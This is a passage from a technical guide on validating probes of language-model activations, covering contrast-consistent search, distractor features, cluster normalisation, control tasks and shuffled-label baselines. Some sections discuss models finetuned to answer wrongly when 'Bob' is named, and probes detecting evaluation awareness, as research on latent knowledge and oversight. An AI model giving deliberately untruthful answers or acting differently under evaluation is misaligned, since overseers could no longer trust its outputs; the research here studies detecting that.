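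A sharper test would use two relations with the same subjects and the same type of answer. Capital city and largest city are both among the 28 relations, and for France the answer to both is Paris. A decoder for capitals that only looks up a prominent city will get France right. For Australia it will tend to give Sydney, while a decoder that captures the relation should give Canberra.

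## Check whether an unsupervised probe has found the most prominent feature

Labels let a researcher choose which distinction a probe should learn, though the probe may still learn a shortcut. An unsupervised probe is trained without labels to find a direction along which the activations differ in some specified way. The researcher then interprets that direction, for example as the difference between true and false statements. If another feature separates the activations more clearly than truth does, the probe will probably find that feature instead.

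### How contrast-consistent search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) developed the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS aims to find the correct answers encoded in a model's activations, even when the model's output is false. For each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they make two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", so one must be true and the other false. They then record the model's activation at the last token of each text.

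The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one comes from "Yes" and the other from "No". To remove it, they subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true. With $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text, training minimises the average over all pairs of

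$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero. The second term penalizes such a probe, because it is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. The final score is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, and a score above 0.5 counts as "yes".

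The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and kept the more accurate one, so their evaluation used labels at this last step. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, and 83.7 per cent for a supervised probe.

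### Why other features satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Let $h$ be any feature of the question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If the probe outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$, the loss is

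$$\left[h - (1-(1-h))\right]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

and the final score is $h$. The proof does not establish that a linear probe can compute every such feature or that training would find it. For that, the activations need a direction along which the feature flips between the two texts.

A random word at the end of both texts does not flip. A probe that reads only the word gives both texts the same probability, which leads to a high loss. But the model may also represent combinations of the word with the answer. Suppose the texts are film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" and then by "Banana" or "Shed", and one dimension of the activation has these values:

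| | Banana | Shed |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 1 | 0 |
| "negative" | 0 | 1 |

If each word appears in half the reviews, both row means are 0.5, so normalisation turns the 1s into +0.5 and the 0s into −0.5. The dimension is now positive in the first text and negative in the second for a "Banana" review, and the reverse for a "Shed" review. A probe that reads this dimension can bring the loss close to zero while classifying only the random word.

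Truth has the same structure. If "positive review" and "negative review" replace "Banana" and "Shed", the table shows whether the answer matches the review. In both cases the probe reads an interaction between the answer and something else in the text, and the loss is the same. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, use this mechanism to explain how words shared by both texts can mislead CCS. They cite evidence that language models represent such interactions even between arbitrary features. This fits Houghton and colleagues' finding that nonlinear networks developed interactions absent from their training data.

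Which interaction the probe finds depends largely on size. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the projections of the two normalised activations onto a direction. Both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

$$\text{Var}(X-Y) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which allows the probe to be confident. The last term increases the variance when the projections have opposite signs, which makes the probabilities consistent. Directions with large variance therefore tend to have a low CCS loss.

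Burns and colleagues also tested a simpler method that uses the top principal component of the differences between paired activations, which is the direction in which those differences vary most. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Emmons that found this method about 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS, although it does not use the logic of negation.

### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues used the random words in their first experiment, with IMDb film reviews and activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla, a model with 80 layers and 70 billion parameters. They appended "Banana" to both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and measured how well it classified the reviews' sentiment and the appended words.

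Without the added words, the unsupervised methods classified sentiment well. Adding the words reduced their accuracy on sentiment to about 50 per cent, which is chance. The top principal component and k-means clustering classified the added words well instead. The CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, split into two groups, and a substantial number classified the words perfectly. A supervised probe still classified sentiment well, so the information about sentiment was still there, but it was less prominent than the added word.

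The effect varied by dataset and model. On DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, the top principal component and k-means still found the correct answers in Chinchilla. T5-FLAN-XXL, a smaller model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the added words, although some of its CCS probes also learned them.

Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten. This doesn't prevent the probe from picking a distractor, since a distractor can reach as low a loss as truth, and it hides how much the runs disagree. Reporting every seed, as Farquhar and colleagues did, would reveal that disagreement.

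Real datasets rarely contain anything as artificial as "Banana" and "Shed", so Farquhar and colleagues also inserted a person's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everybody copies and added, at random, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

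Farquhar and colleagues point out that this probe may only detect whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match, rather than track a character's beliefs. A third experiment avoided that problem by leaving the opinion unstated. In the prompt's examples, Alice always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct one.

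### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues' remedy is to normalise the activations separately within groups that share a distractor. The researcher does not need to know what the distractor is:

1. Average the two activations of each pair. What differs between the texts, including which of them is true, should largely cancel out, while a word that both texts contain remains.
2. Cluster these averages. Laurito and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
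3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "positive" texts from each "positive" text and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "negative" texts.
4. Train CCS or another unsupervised probe on the result.

In the table above, the "Banana" cluster has a mean of 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", so subtracting these means leaves zero everywhere. The same happens in the "Shed" cluster. But each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews, so the dimension that shows whether the answer matches the review keeps its values of +0.5 and −0.5.

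These are the average accuracies for Mistral-7B on the correct sentiment:

| | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Top principal component with cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Supervised probe | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Laurito and colleagues normalised the test data in the ordinary way, so the gains come from a better direction and not from cleaner test data. The method usually helped in the five other models they tested, though it made the results worse for Phi-2 when Alice stated her opinion. They found that Alice's opinion affected ordinary CCS less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. They could not reproduce the experiment in which Alice's opinion is left unstated in any of three models, perhaps because those models were much smaller than Chinchilla.

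Cluster normalisation only works if the averages contain the distractor and not the answer. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. It is not guaranteed, because both texts in a pair contain the same review, so their average may reflect the review's sentiment. If the clusters followed sentiment, the "positive" texts in each cluster would be either all true or all false, and subtracting their mean would remove the answer. A distractor that perfectly predicts the answer would cause the same problem.

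Cluster normalisation also does not make a probe independent of the prompt. On CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims, the top principal component had an accuracy of 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 with a prompt that asked the model to take each claim literally and avoid common myths. Cluster normalisation changed neither figure. There was no distractor to remove here, and the prompt seems to have changed how the model represented truth.

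### The case for doing without labels

The argument for unsupervised probes is that labels come from people, who can be wrong. *How well do truth probes generalise?* argues that labels encourage supervised probes to predict what humans would call correct, which may differ from what the model represents as correct. If a model eventually has knowledge that people lack, nobody will be able to supply the right labels. Farquhar and colleagues criticise CCS but accept that this is a serious problem for supervised probes. They add that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing a model's knowledge, as opposed to our own.

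Burns and colleagues offer some evidence that CCS can be independent of a model's answers. They put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This did not affect most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

Labels protect against a probe learning "Banana" or "Shed", because a word assigned at random does not help predict the label. But a supervised probe can still learn a feature that agrees with the labels throughout training. A supervised probe for truth could learn what most people believe, just as the pair probes learned that "animal" is usually a category. An unsupervised probe could learn the same thing, so removing the labels avoids one source of bias but doesn't show that the probe has found truth.

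The difference in performance between supervised and unsupervised probes can be small. *How well do truth probes generalise?* compares eight ways of finding a truth direction in Llama 2 13B, training about 1,500 probes on 18 datasets and testing each probe on all 18. The supervised methods appeared to do better overall, but most methods performed similarly.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

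To tell whether a probe follows truth or the model's answers, we need cases where we know both and they differ. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues created such cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by finetuning models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. They finetuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 finetuned models.

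In the main test, the researchers trained each probe on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, and tested it on the hardest quarter with Bob. They measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour the probe recovered:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor, which averaged 0.53, comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling, which averaged 0.87, comes from one trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt.

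| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on both texts of each pair | 0.75 | not applicable |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Top principal component | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The last column counts against unsupervised probes, because their main advantage is supposed to be that they can use questions nobody can label. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. One likely reason is that the full set mixes Alice's prompts with Bob's, so a probe can pick up the difference between them instead of the intended feature. The full set also includes harder questions, so this comparison does not isolate the cause.

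A test on Mistral 7B supports the idea that prominent differences are a problem for unsupervised probes. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording and format of the prompts, the share of the gap recovered fell from 0.67 to −0.01 for CCS and from 0.59 to 0.06 for the top principal component. Logistic regression on the same pairs of texts fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Ending every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was correct brought CCS back up to 0.52 and the top principal component to 0.64.

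Supervised probes usually followed the truth in the middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output, so a probe trained on Alice's correct answers predicted Bob's wrong ones. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output were the same, so the training labels could not distinguish them. CCS and the top principal component rarely made this mistake. Their performance on Bob's questions was also easier to predict from their performance on Alice's, although it was often low on both.

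Mallen and colleagues cite an earlier result by Roger that some probes with random weights scored well once the sign of their direction was chosen, without any training. An unsupervised probe should therefore be compared with many random probes whose signs were chosen in the same way.

### Safe and harmful versions of a claim

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extend CCS with a further consistency check. They write a safe and a harmful version of each claim, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead", and add "Yes" or "No" to both. A CCS probe then gives four scores: $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the safe version, and $h^+$ and $h^-$ for the harmful one. Agreeing with the safe version should go with rejecting the harmful one, so $s^+$ should be close to $h^-$, and $s^-$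 close to $h^+$. Polar consistency measures the mismatch:

$$\text{PC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s^+ - h^-)^2 + (s^- - h^+)^2\right] \cdot \text{sign}(s^+ - h^+) \cdot \text{sign}(h^- - s^-)$$

Small positive values are good, and negative values mean that the probe favours different versions depending on whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both versions or rejects both:

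$$\text{CI} = s^+ h^+ + s^- h^-$$

These measures catch some distractors. If a random word is the same in both versions and the probe reads only that word, the scores might be $s^+ = h^+ = 0.9$ and $s^- = h^- = 0.1$. Polar consistency is then zero, which looks fine, but the contradiction index is 0.82, which is a clear warning. However, any feature that separates the two versions will pass. A probe that detects a hostile tone could have the same scores as one that detects what the model believes, with $s^+ = h^- = 0.9$ and $s^- = h^+ = 0.1$, giving a polar consistency of zero and a contradiction index of 0.18.

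Sadiekh and colleagues applied the measures to 16 models. As a control, they took pairs that differ by the word "not" and replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. Switching between negated and reworded pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. They left out cases where the probe's accuracy was below 0.625.

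This is good evidence that the scores depend on negation and not just on an extra token. "Not" was also about equally common in safe and harmful sentences, so a probe could not separate the two by looking for that word alone. But negation changes a sentence's tone, its probability and how acceptable people would find it, as well as whether the model represents it as true. Replacing "not" with "ttt" disturbs all of these at once and makes the sentence ungrammatical, so the control does not rule out a prominent distractor.

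The main experiments also include no competing feature like the words "Banana" and "Shed". A simple way to add one would be to append one of two random words to each version, chosen independently of whether the version is safe or harmful, and measure whether the probe separates the versions by safety or by appended word.

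## Compare the probe with controls that break the link

Appending random words adds a competing feature for the probe to detect. More often, researchers remove the link that the probe should detect, leave as much else as possible unchanged, and measure how much of the score remains. Each control can only rule out explanations that would still work without the link, so its usefulness also depends on what it leaves unchanged.

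| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys | What a probe that beats it has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random label per word | The identity of each word | Any connection between the label and the word's properties or context | It does better than memorising an arbitrary label for each word |
| All labels shuffled | The activations and the number of examples per label | Every connection between activations and labels | Something in the activations predicts the labels, perhaps a confound |
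| Labels shuffled within groups | Each group's share of positive labels | Whatever separates examples in the same group | It uses more than group membership |
| Partners shuffled between pairs | Each item and how often it occurs | Which items belong together | The score depends on the pairing, though not necessarily on the intended relation |
| Untrained model | The texts, the architecture and the probe | Everything the model learned | Training added something that helps the probe |
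| Random directions | The activations | The choice of direction | Its direction is better than an arbitrary one |
| Matched unrelated items | Frequency and vector length | The link | The pair scores higher than equally distinctive strangers |

### A random label for every word

A probe with enough capacity and training data can learn a task by itself from little more than the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised control tasks to measure this ability. In part-of-speech tagging, the real task has 45 tags. For the control task, they draw one random tag $C(v)$ for each word $v$ in the vocabulary and give it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the context:

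$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \big(C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)\big)$$

"Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence and "under" a plural noun. Common tags are drawn more often, so both tasks have roughly the same mix of labels. A probe can only do well by recognising each word and remembering its tag. The highest possible accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose words also occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two tasks:

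$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from recurrent networks. These are the results in per cent:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
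| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. The tiny gain on the real task may therefore come from a greater capacity to memorise. The larger probe also often mistagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural.

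Hewitt and Liang recommend much smaller probes than were usual at the time. A hidden layer of 10 units was enough to predict parts of speech. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also raised selectivity in some settings, but dropout, the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not do so reliably. A linear probe is a good default, though it can miss information. In predicting which word another word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3 per cent accuracy and the simpler bilinear probe reached 89.0 per cent. The more accurate probe had a selectivity of −0.7, so its extra accuracy could reflect either nonlinear information or memorisation.

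### Why selectivity can fall for an unrelated reason

It is tempting to treat accuracy on the control task as a property of the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which trains a series of vectors to place before the text so that the model itself outputs the label. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

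| Method | Trained GPT-2, real task | Trained GPT-2, control task | Random GPT-2, real task | Random GPT-2, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Accuracy on the control task was lower on the random model than on the trained one for all three methods, with the largest drop for prompting, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe's own capacity. The two baselines also lead to opposite conclusions about prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, which suggests that it memorises most, but on the random model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns least by itself.

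A probe has to tell words apart to memorise arbitrary labels, which is easier when each word has a distinctive activation. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 95 per cent accuracy in two models, but scores 60 per cent on the control task in the first and 80 per cent in the second, because the second model's activations are more distinctive for each word. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is then 35 points in the first model and 15 in the second, even though the probe identifies parts of speech equally well in both.

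Differences in selectivity between layers are hard to interpret. In ELMo, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2 per cent on the first layer to 96.6 per cent on the second, while its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe there has to rely more on other information. Their explanation is plausible, but the higher selectivity doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

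Selectivity can be negative even for a property that the model represents. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed two Pythia models through training. For two properties of a word's place in the sentence's grammatical structure, selectivity rose steadily but was below zero at every checkpoint. Wang and colleagues explain that the control labels depend only on the word, which is easy to read from the activations, while these properties depend more on context.

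They also found the opposite distortion. For statistics about word sequences, no sequence in the test data had occurred in training, so the probe could not learn the control task and its $R^2$ on that task was negative. Subtracting this negative score made selectivity higher than the real score. Studies should therefore report the real and control scores as well as the difference.

### Shuffling all the labels

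A simpler control shuffles the labels across all examples, so two occurrences of the same word may have different labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses this control on a probe that sorts questions into three classes according to the evidence supplied with them. Across 13 models, accuracy averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, almost exactly chance, and ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real ones. The paper correctly concludes that the probe depends on meaningful labels and does not simply separate arbitrary classes, but a probe that had learned the length or topic of the texts could produce the same gap. A shuffled score well above chance would be more informative, because it would indicate a mistake in the evaluation, such as using the test labels to select features.

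Giving each item a fixed label can amount to the same control. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) randomly assigns one of four answers to each question in a visual benchmark. If no question appears in both the training and test data, memorising those answers doesn't help on the test, so the control can only score about 25 per cent.

The weakness is more serious for pair probes, because shuffling all the labels also destroys the item effects. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained a probe to predict from the representations of two countries whether they share a border. Across six models, its accuracy was between 81 and 87 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent when all labels were shuffled, so selectivity was between 0.30 and 0.37. But some countries have many neighbours and islands usually have none, so the probe could beat chance without comparing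 the two countries.

Suppose a data set has 40 pairs. Germany and China each appear with nine neighbours and one other country. Portugal and Ireland each appear with their only neighbour and nine other countries. One probe reads only the first country and answers "border" for Germany and China and "no border" for Portugal and Ireland. Another detects every border. If we train both again on each set of labels and test them on new pairs with the same proportions, their accuracies in per cent are roughly:

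| Labels | Probe that reads only the first country | Probe that detects every border |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 90 | 100 |
| All shuffled | 50 | 50 |
| Shuffled within each first country | 90 | 90 |

Shuffling all the labels gives the first probe a selectivity of 40 points, so it passes. Shuffling labels only among pairs with the same first country leaves Germany with nine positive labels out of ten, and the first probe's selectivity drops to zero. The second probe keeps a selectivity of only 10 points, because the first country already predicts the labels so well. A real link would be easier to detect in a data set where every country has as many positive as negative pairs.

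This control keeps the item effects of the first country but not those of the second. To keep both, a researcher can find sets of four pairs such as Germany–Poland and Portugal–Spain, which share borders, and Germany–Spain and Portugal–Poland, which do not. Reversing all four labels breaks the link but does not change how many positive labels each country has. After many such reversals on randomly chosen sets, a probe that only adds two item effects should do about as well as before.

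### Fit the control to the confound

A control is most useful when it preserves the shortcut that the probe might be using. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) rejects the usual control task for its probes of character counting, on the grounds that word identity alone gives the probes no basis for the task. Position is a more likely shortcut for activations taken from long texts.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two models solve problems step by step in writing and recorded the activation at each token. They then inserted each activation into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and checked whether the answer was correct. They trained a linear probe to predict from an activation whether inserting it would lead to a correct answer. Insertions work more often early in the text,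 so the probe could have scored well by detecting the token's position.

Their first control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Their second shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but makes it random which questions succeed. These are the average AUROCs over 25 tasks:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
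| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity within positions | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The random labels test how well the probe can use position when position completely determines the label. The shuffled labels are more relevant here because they test how much position helps with the real success rates. It helped very little, and selectivity within positions was above zero for all 50 probes.

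Shuffling within positions also mixes the labels of different questions. If insertions work more often for easy questions, a probe that recognises easy questions will beat this control. Shuffling the labels within each question would test that explanation. The four-way reversals, with questions as rows and positions as columns, would preserve the success rate of each question and each position.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses labels that change from token to token. Its control gives each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence, which preserves the order in which labels follow one another. On three artificial tasks, the control probes did no better than guessing from position, with accuracies of about 0.50, 0.24 and 0.18, while the real probes scored at least 0.938.

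### Shuffled partners and matched strangers

Similarity scores have no labels to shuffle, but their pairs have partners. Take $n$ linked pairs in which every item occurs once, and exchange the second items at random. The same items are present before and after, so in the sum of item and pair effects everything but the pair effects cancels:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{linked}} - \bar{s}_{\text{shuffled}} = \bar{r}_{\text{linked}} - \bar{r}_{\text{shuffled}}$$

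This fails when item effects multiply and distinctive items tend to occur together. Suppose one pair has two items of strength 1, another has two items of strength 3, and each pair's score is the product of its items' strengths. The original pairs score 1 and 9, an average of 5. After the exchange, both pairs score 3, so the average falls even though the items in the original pairs were not linked. This can easily happen in real data, because rare words often occur with other rare words.

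The remedy is to exchange partners only between items that are about equally distinctive, or to replace one item with an unrelated item of similar frequency and vector length. In the invented example, the unlinked pair "quartz" and "pelican" had a cosine of 0.67, higher than the 0.65 of the linked pair "pelican" and "harbour". Suppose "zither" is not linked to "pelican" but has a common part as long as that of "quartz". Its cosine with "pelican" is also 0.67, so "quartz" scores no higher than its match. An ordinary unrelated item has a cosine of 0.50 with "pelican", so "harbour" scores 0.15 higher than its match.

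Matching on length alone can go wrong, because vectors can be long for different reasons. Suppose a stranger has a common part of length 1 and a word-specific part of length 3. Its vector is as long as that of "quartz", but its cosine with "pelican" is only 0.22, so "quartz" would seem strongly linked to "pelican" by comparison. It is safer to also match on each item's average score with many unrelated items.

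Even a well-matched but unrelated control item may be less expected in the sentence or share less wording with the other item. Either difference could explain the probe's result, so each needs a separate test.

### Untrained models

Running the same probe on a model with random weights shows how much of the score is available without training. The result depends on which weights are random. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy, close to its results on the trained layers. In the random copy of GPT-2, where the word vectors were random too, logistic regression reached only 38.8 per cent. The studies differed in other ways, but trained word vectors clearly give a probe much more information to use.

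*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing findings against a randomised network, because a result can be far above chance and still no better than one from a model that has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social judgement in a dead salmon. In the paper's own example, a probe on a BERT model with random weights predicts the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. It is better to use several randomised networks than one, because their scores show how much the baseline varies.

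The paper also lists milder alternatives, including resetting a single block, using a partly trained checkpoint and rotating the activations at random. Resetting one block tests what that block contributes. A random rotation leaves every cosine unchanged, so it can only test claims about individual dimensions.

A model may have learned something relevant even if a probe does no better on it than on an untrained baseline. The linear probe was about as accurate on ELMo's second layer as on the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. The probe may therefore have used different information in each case.

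### Random directions

Replacing the probe's direction with a random one tests whether almost any direction would have worked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used this control on probes that separate test prompts from ordinary conversations. Ten sets of random directions had an AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer of six models, while the trained probes reached 0.7 or more.

Random directions average an AUROC of 0.5 even if each one separates the groups well, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. The study also reports a narrow spread around 0.5, which is better evidence that random directions separate the groups poorly. Another solution is to score each random direction with whichever sign gives the higher AUROC, as with unsupervised probes.

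Random directions can also differ from the trained one in scale. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) therefore draws them from a normal distribution that matches the trained probe's statistics. When an experiment adds the trained direction to the activations, the random direction should have the same magnitude, as in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026).

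A direction fitted to arbitrary labels is often a stricter baseline than a random one. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the model's sensitivity to changes in its activations lay in the directions used by a probe. On average, a random set of $k$ directions in a space of $d$ dimensions captures $k/d$ of that sensitivity. For several properties, including types of named entity, even the control probes' directions captured more than $k/d$. Comparing the real probe only with random directions would therefore have overstated how specific the result was to the property.

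None of these directions tests whether the wording alone is enough to predict the labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a classifier that uses only the text of each scenario. Its probes consistently beat the shuffled-label controls and generally beat probes trained on 64 random projections of the activations, but they did not beat the text classifier in every model and layer. Where the text classifier does as well, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has computed anything beyond the wording.

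### Count items, not just pairs

A table of 50 by 50 items contains 2,500 scores but only 100 items. If "xylophone" happens to score high with everything, it raises 50 scores at once, so those scores are not independent evidence. With $n$ rows and $m$ columns drawn at random from larger sets of items, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nm}$$

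where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of the two item effects and $\sigma_r^2$ is that of the pair effects and noise. If all three are 1, the standard error is 0.20 for the 50-by-50 table. Treating the scores as independent gives $\sqrt{3/2500} \approx 0.035$, which is almost six times too small.

Resampling whole items, along with all their scores, avoids this. Mehrafarin and Konstas did something similar when they tested each of their 25 probes on the other 24 tasks, which produced 600 scores, with each probe and each task contributing to 24 of them. In Llama, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. To test this difference, they shuffled the types among the 25 tasks rather than among the 600 scores. None of 100,000 shuffles produced a difference as large.

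The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $B$ random shuffles score at least as high as the real data, the $p$-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

Liétard and colleagues used ten shuffles, which is enough to estimate the average control accuracy but cannot give a $p$-value below 0.09. Each shuffle should also repeat every choice made with the real labels. If researchers report the best score from 32 layers, they should also take the best of the 32 layers in each shuffle, so that the real score doesn't benefit from more attempts than the control.

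## Hold the target fixed and change the nuisance

Breaking the link between two words shows how much of a score remains without it. The opposite experiment keeps the link and changes something else, such as how rare one of the words is. If the score changes, it depends partly on that attribute.

The reasoning comes from psychological testing. A test has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports reading its scores as measures of the intended quality. Klein applies this idea to probes, citing Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Some of the evidence is convergent, showing that the score changes when the target does. Some is discriminant, an idea that goes back to a 1959 paper by Campbell and Fiske. For a probe, this means showing that the score does not change with a nuisance when the target is held fixed. Restaurants with good service often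 have good food, so even a perfect measure of service will correlate with praise for the food. But its score for a review should stay the same when someone rewrites only the sentence about the food.

### What each measure can detect

When $0 < \alpha < 1$, the earlier score $s = T + \alpha N$ ranks every example correctly for the target $T$, even though it also depends on the nuisance $N$.

Besides accuracy, Klein uses three measures of this dependence:

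- Leakage is how well the score separates $N=1$ from $N=0$ among examples with the same $T$. It is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, averaged over the two values of $T$.
- The conflict test is the AUROC for $T$ on only those examples where $T$ and $N$ differ, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food.
- Counterfactual change is the average effect of an edit that flips only the nuisance, as a share of the gap between the two target classes:

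$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{\text{mean change in } s \text{ when only } N \text{ flips}}{\text{mean}(s \mid T=1) - \text{mean}(s \mid T=0)}$$

The class gap comes from data in which $T$ and $N$ are unrelated. A positive value means the score moved towards the class that was associated with the new value of $N$ in the training data.

For three simple scores, with $N$ equal to $T$ in 90 per cent of the examples used for accuracy, the measures are:

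| Score | Accuracy (AUROC) | Leakage | Conflict test | Counterfactual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $T + 0.5N$ | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $T + 1.2N$ | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |

The last score depends more on the nuisance than on the target, yet its accuracy is almost perfect because the examples it ranks wrongly are rare. Leakage detects the nuisance in both mixed scores but does not distinguish a small dependence from a large one. The conflict test misses the smaller dependence. It is more sensitive with real scores because they are noisy, so any dependence on $N$ puts some pairs in the wrong order. A good result on the conflict test does not prove that a score is valid, since the score $-N$ also passes it perfectly.

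### Four targets and their nuisances

Klein tested probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in four settings:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edits that both judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | Sentiment about the service | Sentiment about the food | 41% of 210 |
| Biographies (BiasBios) | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 93% of 1,561 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation | 58% of 1,427 |
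| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | First person | 68% of 1,083 |

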